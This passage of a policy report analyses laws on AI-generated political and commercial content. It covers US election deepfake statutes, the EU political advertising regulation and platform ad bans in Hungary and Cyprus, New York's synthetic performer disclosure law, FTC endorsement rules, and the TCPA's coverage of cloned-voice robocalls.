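The size of the Talarico label matters. Hawaii's law exempted labelled fakes, but a video's label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text, so a small label would probably have failed. Under Colloton's reading of Minnesota's law, the question would be whether an ordinary viewer would notice and understand the label. A label saying that a video is AI-made is also weaker than one calling it a parody, because it does not tell viewers that the message is a joke.

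Texas, where Talarico was running, bans such fakes only in the last 30 days before an election. The ban therefore doesn't cover a fake posted in the spring, no matter how many people watch it again in October. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the ban as aimed at impersonation meant to deceive voters. A label would also let the committee argue that it did not intend to deceive.

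The photograph falls outside these laws for a different reason. It damaged a private person's reputation, while election laws protect candidates and voting. The statute before Colloton's court covers fakes of any "individual", but prosecutors would still have to prove an intent to affect an election. Laws that give people rights over their own image come closer to covering the photograph. Wiley Rein reports that they usually apply beyond elections, though some exempt political campaigns. The protester would still have to overcome the federal government's broad immunity from suits under state law.

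### Whether narrower laws could survive

Supporters of AB 2839 thought it was already narrow. Common Cause, which campaigns for election reform, pointed out that it required malice, applied only for limited periods and excluded obviously fake content. Mendez found it too broad but described laws that might fare better. California could cover only false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It could ban demonstrably false statements about when, where or how to vote. Or it could let only candidates harmed by unprotected falsehoods sue, as in defamation.

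These suggestions are useful to legislators, but they are not holdings. None of the decisions in the California, Hawaii and Minnesota cases has upheld an election deepfake law against a First Amendment challenge. The closest court support for narrow drafting is Colloton's decision to leave Minnesota's law in force after interpreting it to exclude labelled parody, and he expressly left the constitutional question for later.

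A different Minnesota law, passed in May 2026 by 197 votes to 1, bans AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. In September a federal judge rejected, for the second time, a request by xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, to block the law. The part of the ruling published in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) concerns the company's delay in suing, as in Franson's case. The law took effect, a success for its supporters, but the refusal does not show that it will survive a full trial.

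Even if Mendez is right about what would survive, the narrower laws would leave out much of what legislators wanted. A ban on lies about voting would cover a recording in a president's cloned voice telling people to stay at home on election day, but not the Talarico video or the altered photograph. A law modelled on defamation might give Talarico a claim if he could show that viewers took the video as fact and that it harmed him. He would probably have to prove this after the votes had been counted.

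## The EU political advertising regulation and the platforms' withdrawal from paid ads

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, depends largely on payment, unlike most US state deepfake laws, but it counts money or gifts that go to an influencer, which the US federal rule leaves out. The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025. By then Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google had stopped selling political ads in the EU, so the 2026 elections tested the companies' bans more than the regulation.

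### What counts as political advertising

Article 3 defines political advertising as the "preparation, placement, promotion, publication, delivery or dissemination, by any means, of a message" that meets two conditions. First, the message must be "normally provided for remuneration", come about "through in-house activities", or belong to "a political advertising campaign". Second, it must either be by or for a political actor, such as a party, a candidate or a minister, or be "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of laws and regulations. A politician's purely private or commercial messages do not count.

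In-house activities are those an organization carries out itself, such as a party's staff making and posting a video. A campaign is a series of linked ads under one contract, even if nobody pays for each ad separately. The definition therefore covers much material that platforms are not paid to carry. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (2025), known as Liberties, understood the definition to include a party's ordinary unpaid posts.

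The duty to label an ad is narrower. It applies only to a "political advertising service", which does not include hosting a message without being paid for it. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, says that the labelling rules do not cover what users upload and a platform spreads for free, unless someone else has paid the user. The European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), a consultation draft, gives the example of a candidate who writes a post and puts it on her own social media page, which is an in-house activity and needs no label.

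This split comes from the EU's powers. The labelling rules rest on its authority over the single market, where advertising counts as a service because people normally pay for it. The rules on targeting, or using personal data to choose who sees an ad, rest on its authority over data protection, which does not depend on payment. So a party that posts for free needs no label but must still follow the targeting rules online. As with the American agencies, the trigger partly reflects what the lawmaker had power to regulate.

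The regulation fully exempts political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, unless they are paid for them in money or in kind. To decide whether an opinion is personal, authorities can consider whether the speaker is promoting a candidacy, regularly campaigns, or speaks on behalf of someone else. Articles and broadcasts under a media outlet's editorial responsibility are also exempt unless they are paid for. The draft guidance gives the example of influencers who accept a free trip to Brussels and in exchange post about a law under negotiation there, which brings their posts under the regulation.

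Where the duties apply, the publisher has to state that the message is a political ad, who is behind it, which election or law it concerns, and whether someone used personal data to target it. A linked notice gives the amount spent and whether the money came from inside the EU. The label has to stay on the ad when people share it. In the three months before an election, sponsors from outside the EU generally may not buy political advertising. Online targeting may use only data that the person supplied, and only with their separate, explicit consent to its use for political ads.

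None of these rules addresses whether an ad is true. As with the American disclaimer, a party could run a labelled fake video and still comply fully, though the video might break other laws.

An advertising company must ask each customer whether an ad is political, and the customer is responsible for the answer. The company has to demand a correction only when the answer is "manifestly erroneous", meaning obviously wrong without further checking. The rules therefore rely on the party with the most to hide to report whether they apply, much as compute thresholds rely on AI developers to report their own training compute.

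### Why Meta and Google left, and what they banned

Google stopped serving political ads in the EU on 22 September 2025. Meta announced on 25 July that it would also stop, and did so on 6 October. Axios' *Meta will no longer accept political, election or issue ads in EU* (2025) described the two as the EU's biggest digital platforms. Both had stopped before the Commission published its final *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) on 8 October, two days before the regulation applied in full.

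Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) attributes the withdrawal to "an untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty". Since 2018, Meta had already required political advertisers to prove their identity, labelled their ads with who paid, and kept the ads in a public library. Its most specific complaint was that the limits on targeting would make ads less relevant to the people seeing them.

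Who Targets Me, a group that monitors online political advertising, argues that the platforms would probably have kept selling political ads if the EU had limited the law to transparency and checks on advertisers' identity, without rules on targeting. That is plausible for Meta, but some of Google's objections would have applied even without the targeting rules. According to PPC Land's *Google Ads API enforces new EU political advertising declarations*, Google said that it could not reliably recognize ads about issues, as opposed to candidates, across so many ads, and that it lacked dependable data on local elections in 27 countries.

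In *Political Advertising After the TTPA* (the regulation's usual abbreviation), Sifaoui (2025) attributes the withdrawal to the design of the companies' automated ad auctions, which find likely audiences quickly but do not keep the kind of record a regulator could inspect. Sifaoui expects the withdrawal to be a step towards compliance, as happened after earlier EU privacy law. Who Targets Me doubts that Meta and Google would return even if the EU changed the regulation.

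Google and Meta still have to identify political ads after leaving the market, because they need to know which ads to refuse. According to the draft guidance, a company that refuses political ads must still ask its customers whether an ad is political. Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) copies the source test and the aim test from the regulation and also covers any ad that features a party, a national officeholder, or a candidate for national office or the European Parliament. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* covers ads by or about a candidate, ads about any social issue, and anything the law regulates as political advertising.

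Both bans cover at least as wide a range of subjects as the regulation, but they are narrower in that they apply only to ads. Meta expressly allows politicians to keep posting for free.

| How a party's message reaches voters | Label required by the regulation | Meta's and Google's bans |
|---|---|---|
| The party pays the platform to show it | Yes | Banned |
| The party's staff post it for free | No, though it is political advertising and the targeting rules apply | Allowed |
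| The party pays an influencer to post it, in money or in kind | Yes, and the influencer has to provide it | Outside the ad bans unless someone pays to boost the post |
| A supporter posts a personal opinion unpaid | No, because it is not political advertising | Allowed |

Meta's ban on political ads may be narrower in Hungarian than in English. Liberties noticed that the English version covers any ad by a candidate, while the Hungarian version can be read as covering only those that also aim to influence an election. The difference might be a translation error, but Meta often let Hungarian candidates run ads that looked like constituency news, which fits the Hungarian wording better.

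The ban also blocked harmless ads. In *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban*, published by the regional network SEE Check, the Croatian fact-checking outlet Faktograf says that Meta at first approved none of its ads. Faktograf changed its approach and eventually got its campaigns running again.

### Hungary: ads that Meta recognized too late

Liberties followed the months before Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 in a series of briefs for the Commission. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), published in March, covers late October to 20 February, and the April brief covers the official campaign. Both rely mainly on the think tank Political Capital and on news outlets such as the fact-checking site Lakmusz. They document cases that journalists and researchers found, which is good evidence that some political ads got past Meta's ban but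 cannot show what proportion did.

The clearest case is the National Resistance Movement, which has links to Megafon, a network of pro-government influencers. Political Capital counted 183 political ads that the group launched on Meta's services between the start of the ban and late March. Meta later classed 84 percent of them as political, but many had reached large audiences by then. The group spent at least 73 million forints, about 200,000 euros, and kept resubmitting removed ads with small changes. Meta's systems could therefore recognize most of these ads, but they did so slowly and one ad at a time, and Meta did not shut out the advertiser.

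Other ads ran through proxy pages, which hide a campaign behind an unrelated identity. Three new Facebook pages posing as lifestyle, entertainment or regional news outlets promoted videos of Bence Tuzson, the justice minister and a candidate. Between 9 October and 26 January they ran 1,257 paid ads, of which Meta classed only 45 (4 percent) as political. That is far below the rate for the Megafon-linked group, perhaps partly because the pages were disguised.

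A page named "Not Our War" published only AI-generated videos that played on fear of war. It had just a few hundred followers, but paid promotion gave several videos audiences in the hundreds of thousands. From February it aimed its ads only at five towns in Tuzson's constituency. By mid-February Meta had removed 15 of the page's 129 ads, reportedly for violent images rather than for political content. The ads did not disclose the use of AI, and nobody has publicly identified who ran the page.

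In the last two weeks before the vote, a new profile using a Russian businessman's photograph spent only about 5,000 euros on at least 34 ads against the opposition party Tisza or in favour of the government. Lakmusz reported that at least 6.8 million users saw the ads before Meta removed many, though such totals can count the same person several times.

Campaigners also used influencers. In December 2025 the prime minister's party took friendly influencers to a summit of EU leaders, where they repeatedly posted material that matched the government's messages. On TikTok, which has long banned political ads and treats paid endorsements by creators as ads, reporters found attempts to hire people with small followings. A free trip in exchange for posts would make those posts political advertising under the regulation, but no ad library shows such arrangements, because the platform receives no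 money for the posts.

Sponsors who hid the political purpose of their ads had little reason to fear a penalty in Hungary. Each EU country has to appoint an authority to enforce the regulation and set penalties. In January 2026 the Hungarian justice ministry replied to a freedom of information request about this, saying that it "does not process data" on these matters. Hungary still had no working authority when the campaign ended. The minister in charge was Tuzson, whose candidacy the proxy pages promoted.

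### Cyprus: a systematic count

The Cypriot study is better designed for measuring how often bans fail. Michael Sirivianos and Andreas Andreou, of the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory (MedDMO), started from the official list of 753 candidates in the parliamentary election of 24 May 2026. They searched the public ad libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok for ads naming a candidate or party, starting from the day the regulation began to apply. They could not get the data they needed from X. MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the Rapid Response System* describes the study, and Carolan (2026) reports the main figures in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*.

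At least 2,457 political ads passed Meta's checks and reached voters. Candidates bought many of them through their official accounts, and one candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. Meta removed less than 1 percent of the ads while they were running. On TikTok, the researchers found 887 ads from 67 advertisers, spread across all 15 registered parties, and one removal in the first 220 days. On Google, they found one offending advertiser, with 15 ads filed under categories such as "Arts & Entertainment".

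The figures for Meta and TikTok are minimums, since a search for names misses ads that attack a policy without naming anyone. The Google figure is less certain. According to Liberties, Google deletes banned ads from its public library once it stops them, and the library has no keyword search. Outsiders therefore have to know the advertiser in advance, and could easily have missed an anonymous buyer. Still, official candidate accounts are easy to look up, and the gap between one advertiser and thousands of ads is too large for search problems to be the most likely explanation.

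MedDMO's explanation is that Google verifies who the advertiser is, while Meta mostly asks whether the ad is political and then judges its content. Candidate lists are public, and Meta had already verified many politicians under its old rules. Liberties points out that Meta could therefore have blocked known candidates by account. The regulation's source test suits this approach, because it is far easier to establish whether a buyer is a candidate than whether a video about local roads is meant to win votes.

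Meta and TikTok acted quickly once researchers showed them the ads. Within 30 hours of Meta's meeting with the researchers, 687 takedown notices appeared on its platform. That was 172 times the previous single-day record, which implies a record of about four. TikTok removed 631 ads within five days of its meeting. The study took two people about a month each, so the work involved hardly explains why the companies had not searched for the ads themselves.

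Anonymous advertisers were the more serious problem. MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* describes five operations that placed more than 450 ads in the final weeks. Some spread false claims about opinion polls just before the vote, when Cypriot law forbids publishing polls. A foreign government could have done the same, although the study did not show that one had. MedDMO's *Malta general election 2026* (2026) also reported many political ads that broke the platforms' own rules.

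### Whether the end of paid ads helped the far right

Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* claims that the withdrawal most benefits Alternative for Germany (AfD), the country's main far-right party. In the three months before the federal election of February 2025, parties and other political actors spent about 14 million euros on ads. The AfD accounted for only 2.75 percent of the money that went to the major platforms. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD, and the two large centrist parties, the CDU and the SPD, each spent about five times as much.

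By the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, the parties' official digital advertising had fallen to almost nothing. A few hundred ads naming the AfD, CDU or SPD got past Meta but reached few people. Who Targets Me concludes that the ban took a tool away from mainstream parties while leaving in place the recommendation feeds that reward anger over immigration and crime. It accepts that advertising did not decide the election, but thinks the disappearance of ads "probably helped shape the result".

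The figures show which parties lost more advertising, but not whether this lost them votes. To show that, Who Targets Me would need to estimate how many votes the ads had been winning and know what the parties did with the money they saved. It has neither, and it has no comparison with similar places where ads continued. The spending figures are also national, so they are little guide to how much each party relied on ads in one eastern state. The AfD finished second in the 2025 federal election while its rivals were heavily outspending it online, which suggests that ads had been a weak defence. The argument is a reasonable prediction about campaign resources, but it does not explain the result in Saxony-Anhalt.

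For Hungary, the same reasoning suggests the opposite, that the ban weakened the online operation of Fidesz, the nationalist governing party. Fidesz and its allies had dominated online political spending in earlier campaigns, so they had the most to lose. The ban did make their work harder in some ways. The ads that stayed up longest tended to avoid party slogans, and the National Resistance Movement had to keep resubmitting ads that Meta removed.

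However, the two sides responded to the ban differently. Between 1 January and 11 February 2026, Political Capital found 456 ads from pages linked to Fidesz, one from the opposition Democratic Coalition and none from Tisza. Meta had classed 31 percent of the Fidesz ads as political by 13 February and 71 percent by 16 February. Liberties concluded that the ban put those who obeyed it at a disadvantage. It did not compare the reach of Fidesz's disguised ads with that of the open ads they replaced, so its conclusion does not establish whether Fidesz gained or lost overall.

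### Repairs for undeclared ads and for unpaid posts

Unpaid posts and undeclared ads need different remedies. The labelling duty does not apply when a party posts a video for free, even if the platform's feed spreads it to a million people, so stricter enforcement would not help. The duty does apply when a minister's supporters pay to promote him through a fake lifestyle page, but it fails if the sponsor does not declare the ad and the platform does not detect it in time. Most of what researchers documented in Hungary and Cyprus was undeclared advertising. That is partly encouraging, because the EU can improve detection without extending the law to ordinary political speech.

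The most direct improvement would be to check advertisers as well as ads and suspend accounts that repeatedly break the rules. Liberties also wants every EU country to appoint an enforcement authority and asks the Commission to look into Meta's conduct under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections.

A public archive would help outsiders find political ads that the platforms miss. The regulation requires the Commission to set up a European repository of online political ads, but in April 2026 Liberties was still urging it to build one quickly. Liberties wants the archive to include ads that platforms reject or remove under their own bans. The regulation already requires publishers to keep information about removed political ads available. But a sponsor that never declared an ad as political never supplied its name or funding source, so there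 may be little to archive beyond the ad itself.

The regulation covers paid influencers, but they are almost invisible in practice. Liberties thinks the repository will miss them because they count as small enterprises. The regulation's text does not obviously support that reading, since its article on the repository requires smaller online publishers to submit each ad within 72 hours and does not exempt the smallest. The greater obstacle is that the platform does not know about the payment, and an influencer who hides it from viewers is unlikely to report it to the repository.

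Liberties proposes that the EU could use its review of the regulation to make platforms include declared paid influencer posts in an archive. Or it could use the planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law, to create a register of paid influencer content with a separate category for politics. The register could also show which creators earn money from a platform's revenue-sharing programme, how the payments work and roughly how large they are.

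Revenue sharing would be easier to check, because the platform makes those payments and has the records. The records would show which political channels a platform helps to finance, including some whose owners have no sponsor and say only what they believe, but not whether a party has paid an influencer. The register would still depend on declarations for those payments, unless authorities compared the declarations with the accounts of parties and the agencies they hire.

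## New York's law on AI-generated people in advertisements

The EU's labelling duty does not apply when a party's own staff post a message for free, but New York's law on AI-generated people in commercial advertising can cover free posts. Section 396-b of the state's General Business Law, in force since 9 June 2026, requires a business to disclose that an ad for its goods or services contains a "synthetic performer", roughly a computer-made person who does not depict a real individual. The trigger is the ad's commercial purpose, whether or not the business pays anyone to show it. A skincare company that posts a video of an invented woman for free on its own page can owe the same label as one that buys television time.

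### The elements of the duty

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) added the duty to a section from 1965, which makes it a crime for dealers to hide that they are dealers when they advertise in newspapers or magazines or on radio or television. The new duty goes beyond those four channels and applies "in any medium or media".

The law applies only to someone who sells goods or services as a business and makes an ad for what they sell. Read literally, this covers the company whose product is on sale but not the agency it hires, because the agency's own service is advertising. The law firm Croke Fairchild prefers this reading in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) but warns agencies not to rely on it. The law's geographical reach is also uncertain. Neumann (2026), in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law*,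 takes it to cover any ad distributed in the state, but the new duty omits the words "in this state", which appear in the 1965 offence.

The act does not define "advertisement". Croke Fairchild advises companies to check the product listings in their online shops as well as their campaigns, since many now show clothes on AI-generated models.

A synthetic performer is a digital asset made or altered with generative AI "or a software algorithm" and meant to look like a performance by a human being who is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". Because it includes algorithms, the definition might also cover older kinds of computer animation. It does not mention realism, so a stylized figure could qualify if the advertiser intends it to pass for a person, but a cartoon mascot would not. Nobody has tested whether the definition covers an invented face in a background crowd or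 an AI-generated hand modelling a watch.

The duty also applies only if the advertiser has actual knowledge that the performer is synthetic. The first draft of the bill counted what an advertiser's agents and employees knew, but the legislature dropped those words. A brand may therefore avoid the duty by buying a finished video without asking how it was made. Recording how its agency made each image gives the brand the knowledge that triggers the duty. Ball and Ramakrishnan had the same worry about AI laws that would apply once a developer discovers a dangerous property. Croke Fairchild still recommends keeping records, partly because deliberate ignorance looks bad in court.

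The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but the act does not define a violation. A company that runs an unlabelled ad in 200 versions might owe $1,000 if the whole campaign counts as one violation, or $996,000 if each version counts separately.

### Performers, consumers and broadcasters

The law's biggest supporter was SAG-AFTRA, the union of American actors and broadcasters. Hughes (2026) reported in *NYS to require advertisers to say if performers are real or AI* that the bill's sponsor, Senator Michael Gianaris, wanted to protect performers from replacement by AI as well as to inform viewers. The law firm Loeb notes that the definition of a synthetic performer closely follows the union's contract for commercials. That origin helps to explain why the law applies even when the advertiser doesn't pay for placement, since an actor replaced by AI loses the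 same work whether the ad runs on television or on the company's own page.

The consumer side of the argument is less well developed. MSK's *New York State Legislature’s Preliminary Response to AI* (2025) quotes a warning in the bill's official justification that unlabelled synthetic performers "contribute to a false news narrative", which is an odd reason for a law that applies only to advertising.

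The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* objects to California's version on grounds that apply equally to New York's. Viewers already know that ads use actors. Labels such as "dramatization" exist for ads whose scenes people might mistake for a real customer's experience, and the foundation would require an AI label only in such ads. This would be a better trigger if deception were the only concern, although an invented body can also mislead shoppers about how a coat fits. This narrower trigger would not help the model who lost the coat job.

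Advertisers opposed the bill. According to WDBO's *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026), an Associated Press story, the American Association of Advertising Agencies accused it of "injecting compliance uncertainty into the advertising process", and the gaps in the definitions support that criticism. The first draft exempted media companies only if they dealt with a violation within five days of a written notice, but the final act exempts newspapers, television networks, streaming services, billboards and other media whenever they merely carry someone else's ad. A company that is told its screens are showing an unlabelled ad therefore has no duty under this law to take it down. The act also leaves platforms' protection under Section 230 untouched, which avoids the conflict that defeated California's AB 2655.

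### What falls outside, and which law applies instead

| Content | Why section 396-b does not apply | Law or contract that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| An invented voice in an audio ad | The act exempts audio ads | Federal endorsement rules if the voice poses as a customer; telephone law if the ad is a call |
| An invented person in a trailer for a film or game | Exempt if the use matches the use in the work itself | Union contracts, for studios that signed them |
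| A real performer whose speech AI has translated | Exempt if AI does nothing else | Federal endorsement rules if the translation distorts an opinion |
| The likeness of a real person | Viewers can recognize the person | New York's Civil Rights Law, which protects people's control over their likeness |
| AI-made scenery or products | No human performance | Federal and state bans on deceptive advertising |
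| A message with no commercial purpose | The advertiser is not selling anything | Election deepfake laws if it concerns a candidate |

Some of these exemptions are narrower than they look. Croke Fairchild expects advertisers to misapply the translation exemption, because software that reshapes a speaker's lips to match the new language changes the picture as well as the words. The exemption for films and games would probably not cover a company that used a game's invented character to sell soft drinks.

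New York also requires consent for some AI replicas of real people. On the day she signed the disclosure law, Governor Kathy Hochul also signed amendments on digital replicas of dead performers. According to MSK, a conspicuous disclaimer used to protect whoever made such a replica, but the amendments removed this defence. A label is therefore enough for an ad with an invented face but not for one with a dead actor's face, which needs the rights holder's permission. 4A's' *New York Governor Signs Bill Requiring Disclosure of AI-Generated Performers in Advertising* adds that the state's Fashion Workers Act requires living models' consent before anyone makes AI replicas of them.

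The gap for non-commercial messages extends beyond politics. A charity that raises money with pictures of AI-generated famine victims is probably not dealing in property or services, so section 396-b may not require it to label them, however much the pictures influence donors.

### The federal test and a virtual influencer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long regulated endorsements in advertising under its power to stop deceptive business practices. Its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) require disclosure of a material connection between endorser and seller when the audience does not reasonably expect it. A connection is material if it might affect how much weight people give the endorsement, so payment, free goods, family ties or the chance to appear on television can all count. The rule applies even if only a significant minority of the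 audience does not know of the connection.

Payment alone therefore does not trigger the duty to disclose. A film star can take a million dollars to praise a food in a television commercial without disclosing the payment, because viewers expect stars in commercials to be paid. A tennis player who praises an eye clinic on a talk show has to disclose a contract with the clinic, because talk show viewers would not expect one. In the terms used earlier for speed limits, the FTC applies a standard, which depends on what an audience would understand, while New York wrote a rule that applies even to an ad that deceives nobody.

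Suppose a small studio runs a social media account for Ava, a lifelike but invented woman, and posts a video in which she recommends a face cream.

If the maker of the cream pays for the video, the FTC's test requires the post to disclose the payment, because followers may mistake a recommendation in a personal feed for an unpaid opinion. This applies even though Ava does not exist. In 2023 the FTC widened its definition of an endorser to include those who only appear to be people, with virtual influencers and the writers of fake reviews in mind. The guides also count a "dog influencer's" posts as endorsements when a manufacturer sends the owner coupons for a year's food and asks for a mention. If the maker produces the video, New York's law also requires disclosure that Ava is synthetic. If the studio devises and films it alone, it is unclear whether the law requires this disclosure, because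 the studio does not sell face cream and the maker did not create the ad.

The video may be unlawful even with both disclosures. If Ava says the cream has softened her skin, she claims an experience she cannot have had. The guides require endorsers who claim to use a product to actually use it, and a separate FTC rule bans invented customer testimonials. Croke Fairchild stresses that a label does not make such a testimonial lawful.

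If the maker sends the studio free samples and asks for nothing in return, the FTC's test still applies, because free products can be a material connection whether or not the seller requires a post. A single sachet might be too trivial to matter, though. New York's law probably does not apply, because sending samples is not producing an advertisement.

If the studio has no link to the maker and mentions the cream only to fill Ava's feed, neither law requires a disclosure. The FTC's guides likewise require none from a customer who buys dog food with their own money and praises it online. Followers may still think that Ava is a real woman with a real opinion. If the maker then reposts the video, the FTC treats it as an endorsement for which the maker is liable. It is unsettled whether reposting counts as producing an ad under New York's law.

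New York's law covers one common case that the material connection test does not. If the maker owns Ava and shows her silently holding the cream on its own page, followers already expect a company to promote its products, so there is no hidden connection to reveal. New York's law still requires the maker to say that Ava is synthetic.

### Complaints in New York and a second law in California

The act does not say who enforces it and gives consumers no right to sue, so in practice enforcement falls to the state's attorney general. That office has begun receiving complaints from the public, according to Net Influencer's *New York AI Disclosure Law Draws First Complaints*, citing Bloomberg Law. At the end of August 2026, Croke Fairchild knew of no major lawsuit against the law and no guidance from the attorney general on what counts as a conspicuous label.

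The federal government or an advertiser could challenge the law. Hours after Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, the White House issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, though lawyers disagree about whether it was aimed at laws like this one. An advertiser could argue that the state is forcing it to speak. Courts protect commercial speech less than the political speech at issue in the deepfake cases, so New York starts in a stronger position than California did with AB 2839. The law's weakest point may be that it doesn't define "conspicuously".

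California's SB 1050, which SAG-AFTRA sponsored, became law on 16 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) sets no starting date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws. The legislature declared the required label a "purely factual commercial disclosure", evidently anticipating a First Amendment challenge. Unlike New York's law, SB 1050 also prescribes the label's wording, which must stay close to one of two model sentences. The shorter one is "no human performer is depicted".

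SB 1050 is narrower than New York's law in that it covers only realistic performers made with generative AI, and only when they appear prominently, for example by demonstrating the product or delivering the sales message. A face in a background crowd would usually not be covered. SB 1050 is broader in that it includes voices and does not require actual knowledge. It also applies to "any person" who creates an ad and has it published, which could include Ava's studio. Media companies must take down an unlawful ad once they are served with a court order against it, which New York does not require.

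Jablon and Malouf (2026) point out in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next* that enforcement also differs, because California made a violation a form of false advertising, which makes private lawsuits possible. Private plaintiffs there generally have to show that they lost money because of the violation, so a case may depend on whether a label would have changed what they bought.

### Whether labels change what people believe or buy

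The most relevant recent experiments tested news and policy messages instead of product ads, and their results differ. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that policy messages were about equally persuasive whether the label named an expert AI model, a human expert or nobody. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on a representative sample of UK adults, found that people judged labelled text less accurate, but that labels had few other effects. The result did not change significantly when the text was one-sided, as advertising is.

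Neither experiment settles the question for a face cream ad. A reader can judge a policy argument on its merits regardless of who wrote it, but a testimonial is worth something only if the speaker used the product, so an AI label could matter more there. But a disclaimer may not correct the belief it targets. When the FTC tested ads whose testimonials carried the warning "Results not typical", the warning did not adequately correct viewers' impression that the results were typical.

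AI labels may work differently on faces than on text. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), researchers recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they looked at faces. An AI label affected the early stages of processing a face but did not change a brain signal associated with emotional response. If that holds for advertising, viewers could notice the label and still respond emotionally to an AI-generated person.

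Labels seem more likely to affect the advertiser's reputation. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI use in social media, cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, even when the disclosure was mandatory. It also cites a study of news outlets in which detailed AI disclosures led readers to check sources more but reduced trust and subscriptions. Subscribing is closer to a buying decision. If the same happens with ads, the label could give brands a reason to hire human performers, as the union hopes, even if shoppers learn little about the product from it. Brands would also have a reason to leave the label off, and a first fine of $1,000 is small compared with the cost of most campaigns.

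## AI voices on the telephone and in broadcast ads

New York's disclosure law exempts audio ads, but the federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts artificial voices in phone calls. The TCPA's trigger is the channel, so the law can apply to an AI voice that deceives nobody but does not apply to a convincing fake in an online video.

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary of 23 January 2024, thousands of voters received a call from what sounded like President Biden. The voice dismissed Republican efforts to draw Democrats into the Republican primary as "a bunch of malarkey", a phrase Biden often uses. It also told people to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had used AI to make the message, according to the U.S. District Court for the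 District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). The caller ID falsely showed a number linked to a prominent person in state politics. Kramer took 36 hours to create and send the calls, according to the League of Women Voters, a civic group that later sued him.

### Why a 1991 law could reach AI voices

On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services and broadcasting, ruled that the act covers AI-generated voices. The act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" but defines neither term. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words.

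The FCC could move quickly because it only had to interpret an existing law. In November 2023, two months before the primary, it had opened an inquiry into AI calls and suggested that the act covered voice cloning. Attorneys general from 26 states agreed, and no commenter objected. The FCC then issued its interpretation as a declaratory ruling, which took effect on release. That September, the Federal Election Commission similarly interpreted its ban on impersonating candidates as applying to any technology.

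Congress wrote the 1991 act to deal with a nuisance, so the act needed neither a definition of AI nor a test for deception. A new AI law would have needed the definition and probably the test. Congress wrote in the act that residents consider automated calls an invasion of privacy "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". The FCC accepted that some AI calls neither deceive nor annoy people, but said that a consent rule lets each person choose whether to receive them.

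Use of the telephone is a good trigger for rules against nuisance calls but an imprecise one for rules against cloned voices, since a dentist's AI reminder call needs consent while a fake president on social media does not. Public Citizen's *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can’t Solve the Larger Problem* welcomed the FCC's ruling but warned that it was not enough to safeguard elections.

The New Hampshire message was also a recording, so the word "prerecorded" would have covered it even without the AI ruling. The ruling matters more for AI agents that make up their replies during a call. Soundboard software lets a live worker talk to people by playing recorded clips, and in 2020 the FCC had decided that the worker's presence did not exempt such calls from the act. It relied on that decision when it refused to exempt AI agents that companies present as the equivalent of a live person.

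### The same voice in six settings

The consent rule applies when someone calls a protected number using an artificial or prerecorded voice without the called person's prior consent. Protected numbers include home lines, cellphones, emergency lines and hospital lines. Telemarketers must get that consent in writing, and emergency calls are exempt. A separate part of the act requires consent for calls to cellphones from certain automatic dialers, even when a live person is speaking.

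The FCC can also grant exemptions. Its consumer guide, *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*, explains that campaigns may, without consent, play artificial or recorded voices to home landlines up to three times in 30 days, but not to cellphones. A campaign can therefore lawfully send AI-voiced messages to landlines without consent, although it must name itself at the start of each one.

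Suppose a company clones a retired senator's voice, with his permission, to campaign against a new fuel tax.

| Setting | Does the act require consent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automated call in the senator's voice | Yes for cellphones; not for up to three noncommercial calls to a home landline in 30 days | The company initiates a call with an artificial voice |
| A customer rings the company and its AI agent answers in that voice | No | The customer initiated the call |
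| Voice message in a chat app | Probably not | The recipient chooses to play it, and an app message may not be a telephone call at all |
| Social media video | No | Nobody makes a telephone call |
| Radio ad | No | Nobody makes a telephone call |
| Live caller reading a script that AI wrote | No, unless an automatic dialler rings a cellphone | A person is speaking |

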